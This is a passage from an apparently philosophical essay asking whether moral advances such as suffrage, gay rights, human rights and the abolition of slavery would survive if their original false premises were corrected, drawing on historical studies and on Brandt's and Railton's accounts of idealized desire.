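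Historians disagree about how people came to believe in human rights. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), Lynn Hunt gives much of the credit to eighteenth-century novels. Readers of Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* followed a servant girl's thoughts for hundreds of pages, and Hunt argues that this taught them to see people of other ranks as having feelings like their own. Around the same time, educated Europeans began to find judicial torture revolting. Samuel Moyn disagrees with this kind of account in *The Last Utopia* (2010), arguing that the rights of the eighteenth century were rights of citizens, which people claimed by founding or remaking a state. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights attracted little attention for decades. On his account, human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s, after socialism and anticolonial nationalism had disappointed many of their supporters.

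Moyn and Hunt are partly explaining different things. Moyn better explains why Amnesty International became famous in the 1970s and not the 1950s, while Hunt is more useful on why European states stopped torturing suspects two centuries earlier. It is hard to show that novels caused this, though, since plenty of slaveholders read them too. Neither historian makes the advance depend mainly on the premise that God owns human beings, which is the important point for our purposes. If Hunt is right, it came less from a belief than from the experience of imagining someone else's life. Richardson did pass Pamela's letters off as genuine, and some readers believed him, but a reader who found out that he had made her up would still know what it was like to imagine being a servant.

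But Moyn argues in another book, *Christian Human Rights* (2015), that Christian thinkers, many of them conservative Catholics, did much to popularize the language of human dignity in the 1930s and 1940s. Without them the Declaration might have read quite differently. Religious belief therefore influenced the 1948 text more than the neutral wording of Article 1 suggests.

### Votes for women

In 1848 a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, rewrote the Declaration of Independence to say that "all men and women are created equal". If a government needs the consent of the governed, and women are among the governed, then women should vote. This argument includes no prediction about how women would use their votes.

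Later campaigners made many predictions. In *The Ideas of the Woman Suffrage Movement, 1890–1920* (1965), the historian Aileen Kraditor distinguishes between arguments from justice, like the one at Seneca Falls, and arguments from expediency, in which suffragists promised that women's votes would do some good. She thinks the second kind became more prominent around the turn of the century, as suffragists needed to win over male voters and legislators. Other historians have found both kinds throughout the campaign, and the same speaker could easily use both.

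Suffragists promised that women would vote out corrupt politicians, close the saloons and, as mothers, refuse to send their sons to war. Jane Addams, who ran a settlement house in a poor district of Chicago, argued in 1910 that a woman could no longer keep her family healthy just by cleaning her own home, because the city controlled the milk, the water and the rubbish. One of the uglier promises came from Henry Blackwell, who told Southern legislators in 1867 that white women in the South could outvote the entire Black population, so votes for women would protect white supremacy.

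Votes for women did not bring the promised clean politics. The 1920 presidential election, the first after the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote throughout the United States, brought in Warren Harding, whose interior secretary went to prison for taking bribes. Women's votes did not end war either, since women could vote in Britain, Germany and the United States long before war broke out in 1939. But the prediction about war may have been partly right. *The Suffragist Peace* (2020), by Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, combined survey experiments with records of international conflict and found that women were on average less willing than men to support using force, and that democracies became more peaceful once women could vote. The effect is hard to isolate because democracies that gave women the vote differed from other countries in many ways, and in any case it falls far short of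 ending war.

Addams's prediction proved much more accurate. The economist Grant Miller tested it in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). American states gave women the vote at different times, from 1869 in Wyoming to 1920 in the last states, so he could compare changes in states that had just done so with changes in states that had not. Within about a year of a suffrage law, legislators were voting differently and local spending on public health had risen by roughly 35 percent. Much of the money paid for health workers to go door to door teaching hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

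Two of Miller's results count against the idea that a general mood of reform produced both the suffrage laws and the spending. The changes came abruptly, right after the laws, and deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene helps to prevent. If children had simply been growing up in richer or more progressive states, we would expect deaths from other causes to fall too.

Some of this benefit depended on a mistake. Politicians expected women to vote as a bloc and to punish anyone who neglected children. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which paid for the care of mothers and infants. By the end of the decade it was clear that women divided their votes much as men did, and Congress let the funding lapse in 1929. This comes close to unwinding, because legislators who had supported a good policy out of fear learned that the fear was unfounded, and enough of them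 lost interest to end it.

The vote itself was never in danger of being lost in the same way. By 1929 women had it, and removing it would have taken another constitutional amendment, which few people would have wanted. Men had never had to show that their votes reduced corruption, and it was hard to see why women should have to once they were voters.

It is less clear how much the predictions helped to win the vote. They also provoked opposition, since brewers who believed that women would ban alcohol paid for campaigns against suffrage. The country adopted Prohibition more than a year before the Nineteenth Amendment. The promise of peace became awkward once the United States entered the First World War in 1917. The largest suffrage organization supported the war effort, and in 1918 President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to pass the amendment because it would help to win the war. If the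 suffragists had made no predictions, some states would probably have acted later, and by Miller's figures more children would have died as a result. But New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, and by 1920 so had several countries with quite different politics, so American women would probably have won it eventually.

### Gay rights

In 1977 the singer Anita Bryant led a campaign in Florida to repeal a law against discrimination. She said that since homosexuals could not have children, they had to recruit other people's. One answer was that recruitment is impossible, because gay people are born that way and can't change. This answer became common in politics, and it was also useful to lawyers. American courts look more sceptically at laws that disadvantage certain groups, and in deciding which groups, they have considered, among other things, whether the group's defining trait is immutable,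 meaning its members can't change it.

"Born that way and can't change" combines several claims about sexual orientation. The first part could mean that orientation is genetic, that it develops before birth for some other reason, or that nobody chooses it, whatever its cause. The second part could mean that people can't change it on purpose, or that it never changes. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

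The largest genetic study, *Large-scale GWAS reveals insights into the genetic architecture of same-sex sexual behavior* (2019), by Andrea Ganna and colleagues, used DNA from 477,522 volunteers to compare people who had ever had sex with someone of the same sex with people who never had. About 409,000 came from UK Biobank, a British medical research project, and the rest were customers of the testing company 23andMe. The researchers found five small genetic differences between the groups that met their statistical standard, each with a tiny effect. They estimated that all common variants together, including the many too weak to identify individually, accounted for between 8 and 25 percent of the variation in this behaviour. Nobody could use the results to predict whether a particular person was gay.

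So there is no "gay gene", but there is a genetic influence. The study measured behaviour, which is not the same as orientation. It would group a man who had one sexual experience with another boy at boarding school with a man who has only ever loved men, and leave out a gay man who never acted on his feelings. Causes other than genes may also act before birth, which would make orientation partly inborn but not genetic. For example, many studies have found that men with more older brothers are somewhat more likely to be gay, and the leading explanation is a reaction in the mother's immune system.

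In *Scrutinizing Immutability* (2016), the psychologist Lisa Diamond and the law professor Clifford Rosky argue that advocates should stop relying on the claim that sexual orientation is immutable. They review studies that asked the same people about their attractions several years apart, and find that a substantial minority of those who reported same-sex attraction, especially women, later reported some change. Attractions can change without a person being able to change them deliberately, as happens when someone falls out of love. Deliberate attempts have a poor record, and the American Psychological Association concluded in 2009 that they were unlikely to work and could cause harm.

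Diamond and Rosky also think the claim is legally unnecessary. Courts protect people from religious discrimination even though people can convert. The Supreme Court also struck down laws against gay sex in 2003 without deciding that orientation was immutable. Justice Anthony Kennedy did use the word "immutable" in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that opened marriage to same-sex couples nationwide, but his opinion relied mainly on the importance of marriage and on people's right to make such intimate decisions themselves.

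Their remaining objection is moral. If gay people deserve equal treatment because they can't help being gay, a bisexual woman who could be content with a man has a weaker claim to marry a woman. The defence also seems to accept that people ought to change if they could. Locke's argument about force has the same weakness. If persecution is opposed only because it can't make converts, the argument gives no reason to oppose a method that could, just as opposing discrimination only because orientation is fixed gives no reason to reject a pill that changes it. Persecuted believers and gay people could better reply that they are doing nothing wrong and that other people have no right to make them stop.

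Polls link the belief that people are born gay to support for gay rights, but the belief may not have caused the support. In 1977 only 13 percent of Americans told Gallup that people are born gay, and by 2018 half did. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 67 percent in 2018. Surveys have also repeatedly found that people who think orientation is inborn are more favourable to gay rights. But a person may first come to like her gay neighbours and then find it natural to believe that they were born that way.

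Experiments give some support to this second explanation. In 2007 Guy Boysen and David Vogel had students read about biological explanations of homosexuality. Those who already had positive attitudes found the material persuasive and said it made them more positive, while those with negative attitudes said it made them more negative. For *Science, Sexuality, and Civil Rights* (2018), Elizabeth Suhay and Jeremiah Garretson gave similar information to a national sample of Americans. It affected what people believed about the causes of homosexuality but had no measurable effect on their support for gay rights. These experiments tested the effect of reading one text in a survey, so they can't rule out a slower effect from hearing the same claim for thirty years from friends, television and the courts. They do make it doubtful that a single correction would change many minds.

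Patrick Grzanka and colleagues found in 2016 that believing sexual orientation is natural did not guarantee tolerance either. The students in their study who were most hostile to gay people often believed that orientation was natural, and also that gay people were all alike and fundamentally different from everyone else. A person who holds all these beliefs may regard homosexuality as an inborn defect.

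Gallup's figures allow a rough check on whether support for same-sex marriage still depends on the belief that people are born gay. In 2018, 67 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage and 50 percent said that people are born gay. Even if everyone in the second group supported it, at least 17 percent of Americans supported it without giving that answer, though some of them thought that birth and upbringing both played a part. Between 2015 and 2018, the belief stayed level while support rose by seven points. Support reached 71 percent in 2022 and was 68 percent in May 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 55 percent to 41 percent over those three years. Gallup's marriage question doesn't show why, but the fall followed years of partisan argument over gender and schools, and no major discovery about the causes of sexual orientation appeared in that time.

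### Comparing the four cases

We can estimate how much each advance depended on its premise, although the estimates are rough.

| Advance | Premise | Evidence on the premise | Historical dependence | Present dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toleration | Force can't produce sincere belief | Right about direct force on an adult, wrong about long pressure on a population | Low to moderate | Very low |
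| Human rights | People are equals because God made them | Disputed | High in Locke's theory, moderate in 1948 | Low for particular rights, uncertain for equal worth |
| Votes for women | Women's votes would clean up politics, end war and protect children | Mostly wrong about politics and war, right about children | Moderate, mainly for the date | Almost none |
| Gay rights | Orientation is inborn and can't change | Partly right about birth, right that efforts to change it fail, wrong that it never changes | Uncertain, perhaps moderate | Low, but probably the highest of the four |

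Votes for women are the most secure of these gains, partly because the vote gave women a way to defend it. A party that proposed to take the vote away would need to win an election in which half the voters were women. Gay people are a small minority and depend far more on what others think of them, so the same loss of support would do them more harm. Their gains are also recent. Most American adults remember a time before same-sex marriage, and about three in ten still oppose it.

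Human rights are hard to classify because support for them could outlast any good argument for equal worth. A government that gave up Locke's theology might still ban torture for many other reasons. It might not notice that it could not explain why everyone counts equally until someone proposed treating less intelligent people as lesser citizens and asked what was wrong with that.

The number of false beliefs corrected at once also matters. Someone might learn from Ganna and colleagues that genes explain only part of the variation in same-sex behaviour. This doesn't show that people choose whom they desire, but he might conclude that they do if he assumes that whatever isn't genetic must be a choice. Correcting his first mistake would then leave him relying on this second one, and his support for gay rights could fall even though he knew more.

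## Checking what happened when the beliefs were given up

Many people have given up some of the beliefs in these cases, so we can look at what they valued afterwards. British politicians lost much of their confidence in free labour within about fifteen years of emancipation. Belief in God has declined over several generations in much of Europe, and in every generation some people leave the religion they grew up in. These are rough tests, because other things changed at the same time and people who drop one mistaken belief often pick up another.

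### Free labour after 1838

The promise that free workers would produce more cheaply than enslaved ones mattered even more to abolitionists once Parliament had voted for emancipation. Green explains in *Emancipation to Indenture* that they saw the British Act as a first step towards ending slavery throughout the Americas. They thought foreign slaveholders would listen only to an argument about profit, and they expected the British colonies to provide the evidence for it. At an antislavery convention in London in 1840, one speaker predicted that free-grown sugar would drive slave-grown sugar out of every market in the world.

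By then the colonies were already selling less sugar. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (Absell 2025) reports that supply from the West Indies shrank by an average of 26 percent between 1838 and 1850. The economic historian Stanley Engerman compared 1839–46 with the last decade of slavery and found that output fell by about half in Jamaica, from roughly 68,000 tons a year to 33,000, and by more than two-fifths in British Guiana. Output rose slightly in Barbados and Antigua, and by about a fifth in Trinidad.

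Barbados and Antigua had almost no vacant land, so most freed people there had to keep working for the estates. Jamaica and British Guiana had vacant land, and many freed people there could grow their own food instead. Trinidad had vacant land too, but its planters paid high wages and drew workers from other islands.

Emancipation was not the only cause of the decline. *A Survey of the British West Indies Sugar Industry* finds signs of distress going back into the eighteenth century. According to Statista, a data company, the number of sugar estates in Jamaica almost halved between 1844 and 1854, when planters were also losing their protection from foreign competition.

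The shortage affected British shoppers. Green reports that the price of sugar rose by about 30 percent in the first two years of freedom, and that the government thought consumption per head had fallen by a quarter since the last days of slavery. Cuban sugar cost about half as much before tax, but a very high import duty kept it out. In 1846 the Sugar Duties Act cut the duty on foreign sugar from 63 shillings per hundredweight to 21. The duty on colonial sugar was 14 shillings, and later cuts removed the difference by 1854. Opponents of the Act warned that it would encourage slavery abroad. Some supporters, including Robert Peel, still maintained that free labour would outcompete slave labour on fair terms. Absell estimates that 57 percent of the gain to British consumers came from trade with Cuba and Brazil, which both relied on slaves.

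The historian Richard Huzzey argues in *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (2010) that this was a quarrel between two kinds of antislavery opinion. One side held that slavery was both wicked and inefficient, while the other held that it could make money but that slaveholders would be punished in some other way. As the West Indies declined, more people adopted the second view and looked to Providence for the punishment they had expected from the market. They replaced one doubtful reason for condemning slavery with another, which suggests that they held the conclusion more firmly than either reason.

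Votes in Parliament support the same conclusion. Huzzey compared two votes from 1850, one on the sugar duties and one on using force against the foreign slave trade. Of the 331 MPs who took part in both, 200 supported force, and 155 of those also voted for free trade in sugar. Those 155 were still willing to fund a navy to chase slave ships, even though they would not make British consumers pay more for free-grown sugar. Parliament never came close to restoring slavery itself. That is good evidence about opinion, though restoring it would also have meant using force to re-enslave people whose freedom Parliament had paid for.

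### What freed people and their replacements lost

Planters responded to high wages by bringing in workers from abroad. In 1838 a small group of owners brought 408 Indians to British Guiana on contracts that bound them to the estates. Abolitionists protested that planters would have plenty of workers if they treated freed people properly. James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office and a son of the abolition campaign's strategist, feared that other countries would copy British recruitment in Africa as a disguise for slave trading. The government overruled him in 1841, and later in the decade it reopened recruitment in India. According to Country Studies, a Library of Congress handbook series, nearly half a million Indians had come to the British West Indies by 1917, including 145,000 to Trinidad. Courts could imprison these workers for breaking their contracts.

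The historian Hugh Tinker called indenture a new system of slavery. Green disagrees, arguing that officials disliked indenture but feared that if the free colonies collapsed, slaveholders everywhere would point to them as proof that emancipation had failed. That fear helps explain why humane officials accepted the scheme, but it doesn't make the contracts any freer. With their original promise, abolitionists had invited the world to judge emancipation by sugar exports, so when exports fell, protecting them seemed to justify a good deal of coercion.

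Emancipation was doing well by other standards. The Baptist missionary William Knibb, an opponent of the planters, said that freed people in Jamaica were better off materially than English workers. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, the economists Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler follow 14 sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913. They argue that planters lobbied governments to evict and jail people who farmed land without title, because workers with no farm to go back to would accept lower pay. According to a summary in the UCLA Anderson Review, planters had less control in Grenada, where plantation crops had shrunk to about a quarter of exports, than in Barbados, where plantations still dominated, and wages rose 38 percent more in Grenada over the period.

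Many people in Britain drew a different lesson from the sugar figures. In December 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle published "Occasional Discourse on the Negro Question", which pictured Black Jamaicans eating pumpkins while the cane rotted, and called for them to be forced to work. John Stuart Mill replied a month later that the essay would help slavery's defenders in America. The two men were on opposite sides again after October 1865, when a protest over land and justice at Morant Bay in Jamaica turned into a revolt that killed about 18 people. Governor Edward Eyre's forces then killed more than 400, flogged hundreds, and burned about a thousand homes. Mill led a committee that tried to prosecute Eyre for murder, while Carlyle led one in his defence, with the support of Charles Dickens and Alfred Tennyson. No court convicted Eyre. Jamaica's elected assembly gave up its powers, and London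 took direct control of the colony.

Disappointment over sugar, the Indian rebellion of 1857 and new racial theories all contributed to this hardening of opinion, and we can't say how much was due to sugar. But Carlyle's conclusion did not follow from the evidence. People who have their own land and turn down low wages are not lazy, and nobody thought English farmers were lazy for doing so. His readers had replaced an error about free labour with a worse one about race. An idealization that corrected both errors would not have moved them in this direction, so the episode shows the danger of correcting only some errors rather than a danger in knowing the truth.

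### Emancipation as an experiment in living

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that people find out whether a moral principle is acceptable partly by living under it, which she calls an experiment in living. In an interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she applies the idea to a favourite argument of American slaveholders, that slaves were happier than free workers in the North. Both groups showed which system they preferred, since people kept escaping from slavery to the North while free workers did not go south to be enslaved.

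Anderson's lecture *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as experiments of this kind and examines what people thought they were testing. Planters and officials wanted to know whether a colony could export crops without slaves. Even friendly reformers had a narrow idea of freedom. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) notes that abolitionists hoped freed people would become "peasants", by which they did not mean smallholders or tenant farmers. Many freed people had other plans, and Anderson concludes that in every case their participation led to more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have produced.

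An advance need not unwind when people lose their original reason for it, if they have lived with it long enough to find a better one. A man who supported emancipation in 1833 because he trusted Adam Smith could have changed his reason by 1843. By then he could read about freed people in Jamaica who chose their own work, kept their families together and built their own chapels, and he could see that they had no wish to return to slavery. That evidence did not exist in 1833.

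But Carlyle had the same ten years to consider and came to the opposite conclusion. Anderson answers that powerful people tend to mistake their own interests for what is right, so everyone affected has to help interpret the results. I think she is right, but her answer already assumes that a freed person's judgment counts as much as a planter's, which Carlyle denied. Experience could confirm equality for people who were willing to listen to everyone, but it could not make others listen. Anderson also doesn't think success was inevitable. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarizes another of her lectures, says that social movements can be reactionary and can fail.

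In the interview Anderson also doubts how much we can learn by imagining a choice. She points out that people often regret decisions they made carefully and with all the available information, because living with the result surprises them. She is criticizing philosophers' thought experiments, but the point also applies to predicting what a campaigner would want after losing a false belief. The prediction might leave out what he would have learned by living in a country without slavery.

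### Morality without God

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that Christian morality could not outlast belief in God. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he mocked the novelist George Eliot for rejecting Christianity but clinging to its morals. He argued that in Christianity God alone knows what is good for people, so its commands have no authority without him. English unbelievers thought they could see for themselves what was right, which Nietzsche took as a sign of how thoroughly Christianity had trained them. He considered the belief in human equality part of Christian morality, and unlike people who worry about losing that belief, he welcomed its loss.

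Nietzsche claimed that unbelievers have no right to Christian morality, which is a matter for argument. He also predicted that they would eventually lose it, though not quickly. In *The Gay Science* he wrote that although God was dead, people might go on showing his shadow in caves for thousands of years.

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic, made a narrower claim in her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy". She argued that words such as "obligation", in their special moral sense, come from a time when people thought of ethics as a law, and that a law needs a lawgiver. She compared people who use these words without believing in a lawgiver to people who still call each other criminals after criminal courts have been abolished and forgotten. She advised philosophers to give up this sense of "ought" if they could, and to use words like "unjust" instead.

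If Anscombe is right, the campaigner who stops believing in God can still call slave traders cruel and unjust, since those words describe what they do, but he can no longer say that a moral law forbids the trade. A person who already hates injustice can oppose it without such a law, but someone who asks why he should care about injustice has lost one of the usual answers.

Secular philosophers have several replies. The oldest comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God condemns slavery because it is unjust, then it is unjust whether or not he exists. If it is unjust only because he condemns it, he could just as well have approved of it. Many believers answer that God's goodness is part of his nature, so he could never have approved. Kant located the moral law in reason, though Anscombe thought it absurd to speak of making laws for oneself. Anderson argues that our obligations are the principles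 we could all accept together. On her view other people are the lawgivers, so the moral law has lawgivers even if God does not exist.

George Eliot would not have accepted that she had no right to her morals. According to her friend F. W. H. Myers, she called God inconceivable and immortality unbelievable, but duty "peremptory and absolute". Nietzsche would have attributed her belief in duty to her evangelical childhood, and he may have been right about its origin, but it takes a further argument to show that she should have given it up.

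### Secular and religious populations

Surveys can test Nietzsche's prediction, at least over the short term. Sweden is one of the least religious countries in the world, and hardly anyone there agrees in the World Values Survey that men should have first claim on scarce jobs. In Egypt, where almost everyone is religious, a large majority agree. In Public Religion Research Institute surveys in the United States, more than eight in ten people with no religion support same-sex marriage, compared with fewer than four in ten white evangelical Protestants. If support for equal rights currently depended on belief in God, we would expect the opposite.

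The psychologist Tomas Ståhl compared believers and disbelievers more carefully in *The amoral atheist* (2021), using four studies with about 4,600 participants from the United States and Sweden. The two groups differed only slightly in how much they cared about fairness and about protecting people from harm. Disbelievers cared less about loyalty, authority and purity, which help hold groups together, and were more inclined to judge actions by their consequences. Ståhl measured what people say they value, not how they behave. He adds that believers tend to care more about their reputations, which could lead them to act on their values more reliably when others are watching.

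None of these comparisons isolates the effect of religion. Sweden is also rich, well educated and peaceful, and people who feel secure may become both less religious and more tolerant. The influence can also run the other way, since some Americans left their churches because they supported gay rights. And the secular countries of Europe were Christian for about a thousand years, so Swedes may still hold values that came from Christianity, as Nietzsche suggested when he wrote that God's shadow would outlast belief in him. Japan looks like a better test because few Japanese people have ever been Christian, but American officials helped write equality into its constitution after the Second World War.

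Bownds (2025), in *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal*, describes a study by Will Gervais and colleagues that gives some support to the idea of a shadow. The study relied on people's well-known tendency to call a side effect intentional more often when they disapprove of it. Even atheists in nonreligious societies intuitively preferred religious belief to atheism. So religion can still influence people who reject it, but a lingering respect for religious belief is different from a belief in equality, and the study doesn't show that belief in equality depends on that respect.

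### People who leave religion

People who leave a religion provide a closer test, because we can compare them with people who stay. The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues use the term "religious residue" for what remains after someone stops identifying as religious. *Religious residue* (2021) reports three studies of people who were currently, formerly or never religious. The first had 3,071 participants in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. The researchers registered their plans in advance for the second, a replication with 1,626 people that also measured giving to charity. In both studies, former believers differed from the other two groups in their thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

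Those two studies compared different people at one time. The third followed 31,604 New Zealanders over several years, so it included data on the same people before and after they left religion. Emma Young reports for the British Psychological Society that people were more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose it and stop. She adds that plenty of people who were never religious volunteer too. Volunteering may become part of someone's identity, which could explain why they continue just as well as any residue of faith could.

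Values seem to fade more than habits do. In a related paper on moral values, also from 2021, Van Tongeren and other colleagues found that former believers kept some of their religious values but gradually came to resemble people who had never been religious. An Irish study, *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*, measured agreement with the Catholic Church's moral teaching. Practising Catholics averaged 3.40 and ex-Catholics 1.57, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. "Liminal" Catholics, who reject much of the Church but haven't quite left it, averaged 1.88, so most of the gap is already present in this group. Some of them probably rejected the Church's moral teaching first and drifted away afterwards.

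Leaving a religion is also a poor proxy for correcting a belief. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* lists several reasons people leave. Some stop believing in God, but others feel no connection with him, can't follow the rules, or fall out with their church. Some Americans stopped calling themselves evangelicals after the 2016 election without changing their minds about God. If such people keep their values, we learn nothing about what happens to values when people give up the belief, because these people still hold it.

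Fear may also outlast belief. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* found that the early stages of leaving religion often brought intense distress and fear of divine punishment, and one participant was terrified that leaving meant going to hell. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) looks at negative religious beliefs that linger after people have left. These cases suggest that a passion can last long after the person sees the mistake behind it, though Hume expected it to stop then. The campaigner who became convinced that God does not punish nations might still feel uneasy whenever a storm struck the colonies.

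### Fading and sudden correction

On this evidence, the abolition of slavery no longer depends on the promise of cheap labour. Among people alive today, concern for fairness and for others' suffering depends little on belief in God, though loyalty, obedience and the Church's own moral rules depend on it more. The long-term prospects are harder to judge, because even a small loss can add up over generations.

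Suppose that people who lose a belief keep 80 percent of their commitment to a value that came with it, and that each later generation keeps 80 percent of its parents' commitment. The value would seem to have survived in the first generation, but the third would have only 51 percent of the original commitment and the fifth 33 percent. If each generation also found new reasons that made up for half of its loss, the fifth would still have 59 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why studies of people who have recently left a religion can't refute Nietzsche, since such studies measure only the first generation's loss.

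A slow decline at least gives people time to find other reasons. Former believers can raise their children among neighbours who still hold the belief, in a country whose laws still reflect it, and the children may learn from experience why those laws are worth keeping. If everybody lost the belief on the same day, nobody would have that time, and anyone whose support depended on other people's support might withdraw it too. Residue would slow the loss in real people, but a procedure that recalculated their values from their corrected beliefs alone would leave the residue out.

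People do not always find better reasons over time. During the 1840s, the British public gradually stopped believing that free labour was cheaper than slave labour, and many people came to believe instead that Providence would punish slaveholders. The new belief helped to keep them opposed to slavery, but an idealization that corrected all their mistakes at once would have removed both beliefs.

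## Running the correction: what different procedures do with the same value

People usually take years to give up a belief. The procedures philosophers propose correct it all at once, at least in imagination, and what survives the correction depends on the procedure.

To compare the procedures, we can give the campaigner a more definite history. In 1787 he hears a sermon warning that God will punish Britain for the slave trade. He wants to know what could have made God so angry, so he reads a ship's surgeon's description of the captives below deck. By 1790 he pities them, and often thinks about them without thinking of God. He still fears for Britain, and without that fear he would never have come to pity the captives. Then someone corrects his belief about divine punishment.

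### Brandt's repeated exposure

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that we ask what people would rationally desire instead of what is good. He wanted a test that used only facts and logic, so that the result would not depend on anyone's moral opinions. He called the test cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody may influence the person with prestige, rewards, punishments, moral language or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and rational otherwise. He applies the test to intrinsic desires, which are desires for things people want for their own sake.

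Under these rules nobody may tell the campaigner that the trade is wicked. He can only remind himself that storms have natural causes whenever one strikes the colonies, and picture the voyage whenever he sees a bowl of sugar. He gives up his desire to end the trade as a means of protecting Britain once he sees that there is no punishment to prevent. His wish that the captives should not suffer is intrinsic, so it still has to be tested.

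Brandt was suspicious of desires that arise from false beliefs. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper describes false belief as the first of four sources of mistaken desire in Brandt's theory. In her example, a woman wants to become a stockbroker because she thinks her parents want her to be financially secure for life, then learns that they care more about whether she is happy. The other sources are advertising or cultural prejudice, an untypical experience such as a single dog bite, and severe deprivation in childhood. But by Brandt's definition, a desire with a false belief in its history is irrational only if it also fails to survive when the person faces the facts.

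Whether the campaigner's sympathy would survive depends on what he has learned to respond to. Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning, in which a response learned by association fades when the associated things no longer occur together. If the thought of a slave ship upsets the campaigner only because he connects it with God's anger, repeatedly picturing the ship without the anger should gradually stop upsetting him. If it upsets him because people are suffocating on board, he pictures their suffering each time he pictures the ship, so his sympathy should survive unless the repetition numbs him.

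He would also have to reflect on how he came to feel it. Piper doubts that such reflection removes many desires. A man who craves wealth because he grew up poor may remember his childhood and congratulate himself on how far he has come. A desire can also begin in error and acquire good grounds later, just as a belief can. The campaigner began reading about the ships for a bad reason, but what he read was true.

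Brandt's test therefore probably preserves his sympathy, but it would also preserve much else. Brandt accepted that some desires resist all correction because people learned them so firmly when young, and wrote that "by my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett objects that this definition counts as rational the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and family. A planter's contempt for Africans could pass the test in the same way if he learned it as a small child.

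Sennett mentions an alternative in which desires that weaken when people face the facts are irrational, those that appear or grow stronger are rational, and those that don't change are neither. If learning more about the voyage strengthened the campaigner's sympathy, it would have a better standing than the planter's contempt. But the contempt still wouldn't count as irrational if no fact could shift it. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper argues that Brandt's method separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

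### Railton's adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a different test in 1986. He imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's view, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning.

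The informed Lonnie gives advice because what he wants for himself may be of no use to the real Lonnie. For example, someone who knows everything has no wish to look anything up, but telling an ignorant person to stop reading would be bad advice.

The campaigner's adviser knows that no punishment is coming and knows exactly what the voyage is like. He started with the campaigner's character, so he probably cares about the captives too. But Railton's question is about what is good for the campaigner. Thomas Clarkson worked so hard against the slave trade that his health broke down and he had to retire for years. The adviser might want the campaigner to lose interest in the cause if he thought mainly of the campaigner's comfort, or to work harder if he cared more about the captives.

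The adviser might also be glad that the campaigner is mistaken. Railton requires the adviser to know the truth but not to share it. If the campaigner goes to meetings on winter evenings only out of fear, and the meetings are worth attending, the adviser has a reason not to correct the false belief behind that fear. The adviser's full information would then leave the campaigner's false belief in place.

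Railton treats moral rightness separately, asking roughly what would be rational from a social point of view if everyone affected counted equally and we had full information. By this standard, abolition is right whether or not the campaigner sympathizes with anybody, because the captives' interests count directly. This protects abolition much better than relying on his feelings, but it assumes the equality that slavery's defenders denied. An idealization that used this standard would therefore assume part of the moral advance from the start.

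### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The campaigner and his adviser both need a great deal of information, and Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. To say which of several lives would be best for someone, the adviser has to know what each would be like, and for some lives a description may not be enough. Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism* and considers two ways the adviser could gain experience of those lives.

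He could live the lives one after another, but each would change how he experienced the next. By the time he reached the life of a sheltered country clergyman who has never heard of the slave trade, he would have heard of it many times. Or he could forget each life before starting the next. He would then experience the clergyman's ignorance as the clergyman does, but he would judge each life without knowing the others, and the judgments might conflict. If he got all his memories back at the end, he would have to combine them, and there may be no neutral way to do so.

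Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. How a fact strikes us depends on our temperament and outlook, so a person who had taken in every fact from every relevant outlook might no longer have an outlook of their own. It is then unclear why the campaigner should defer to this person. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the goals we use to judge a person's life should not be completely alien to that person's own goals.

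Gwern replies that Sobel demands too much by requiring that the adviser never make a mistake. Any moral theory can face cases that nobody can work out, so if such cases refuted the adviser theory, they would refute every other theory too. Several defenders of full information make similar points. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa doubts that the adviser has to live a life to judge it, since knowing the facts about it could be enough. A reader of Gwern's essay adds that some lives may not be comparable, and that a good theory should be able to leave them unranked.

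These replies seem good enough to save a modest version of the theory, which may be all the campaigner's case needs. He has to learn what happens on the ships and that God is not about to punish Britain, but he doesn't have to compare every life he could have led. Once we stop requiring full information, though, someone has to decide which facts he learns, a decision the requirement was supposed to spare us. That decision may change the result, because he might stop campaigning if he hears only that Britain is safe but continue if he also meets a survivor of the voyage.

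### Wide reflective equilibrium

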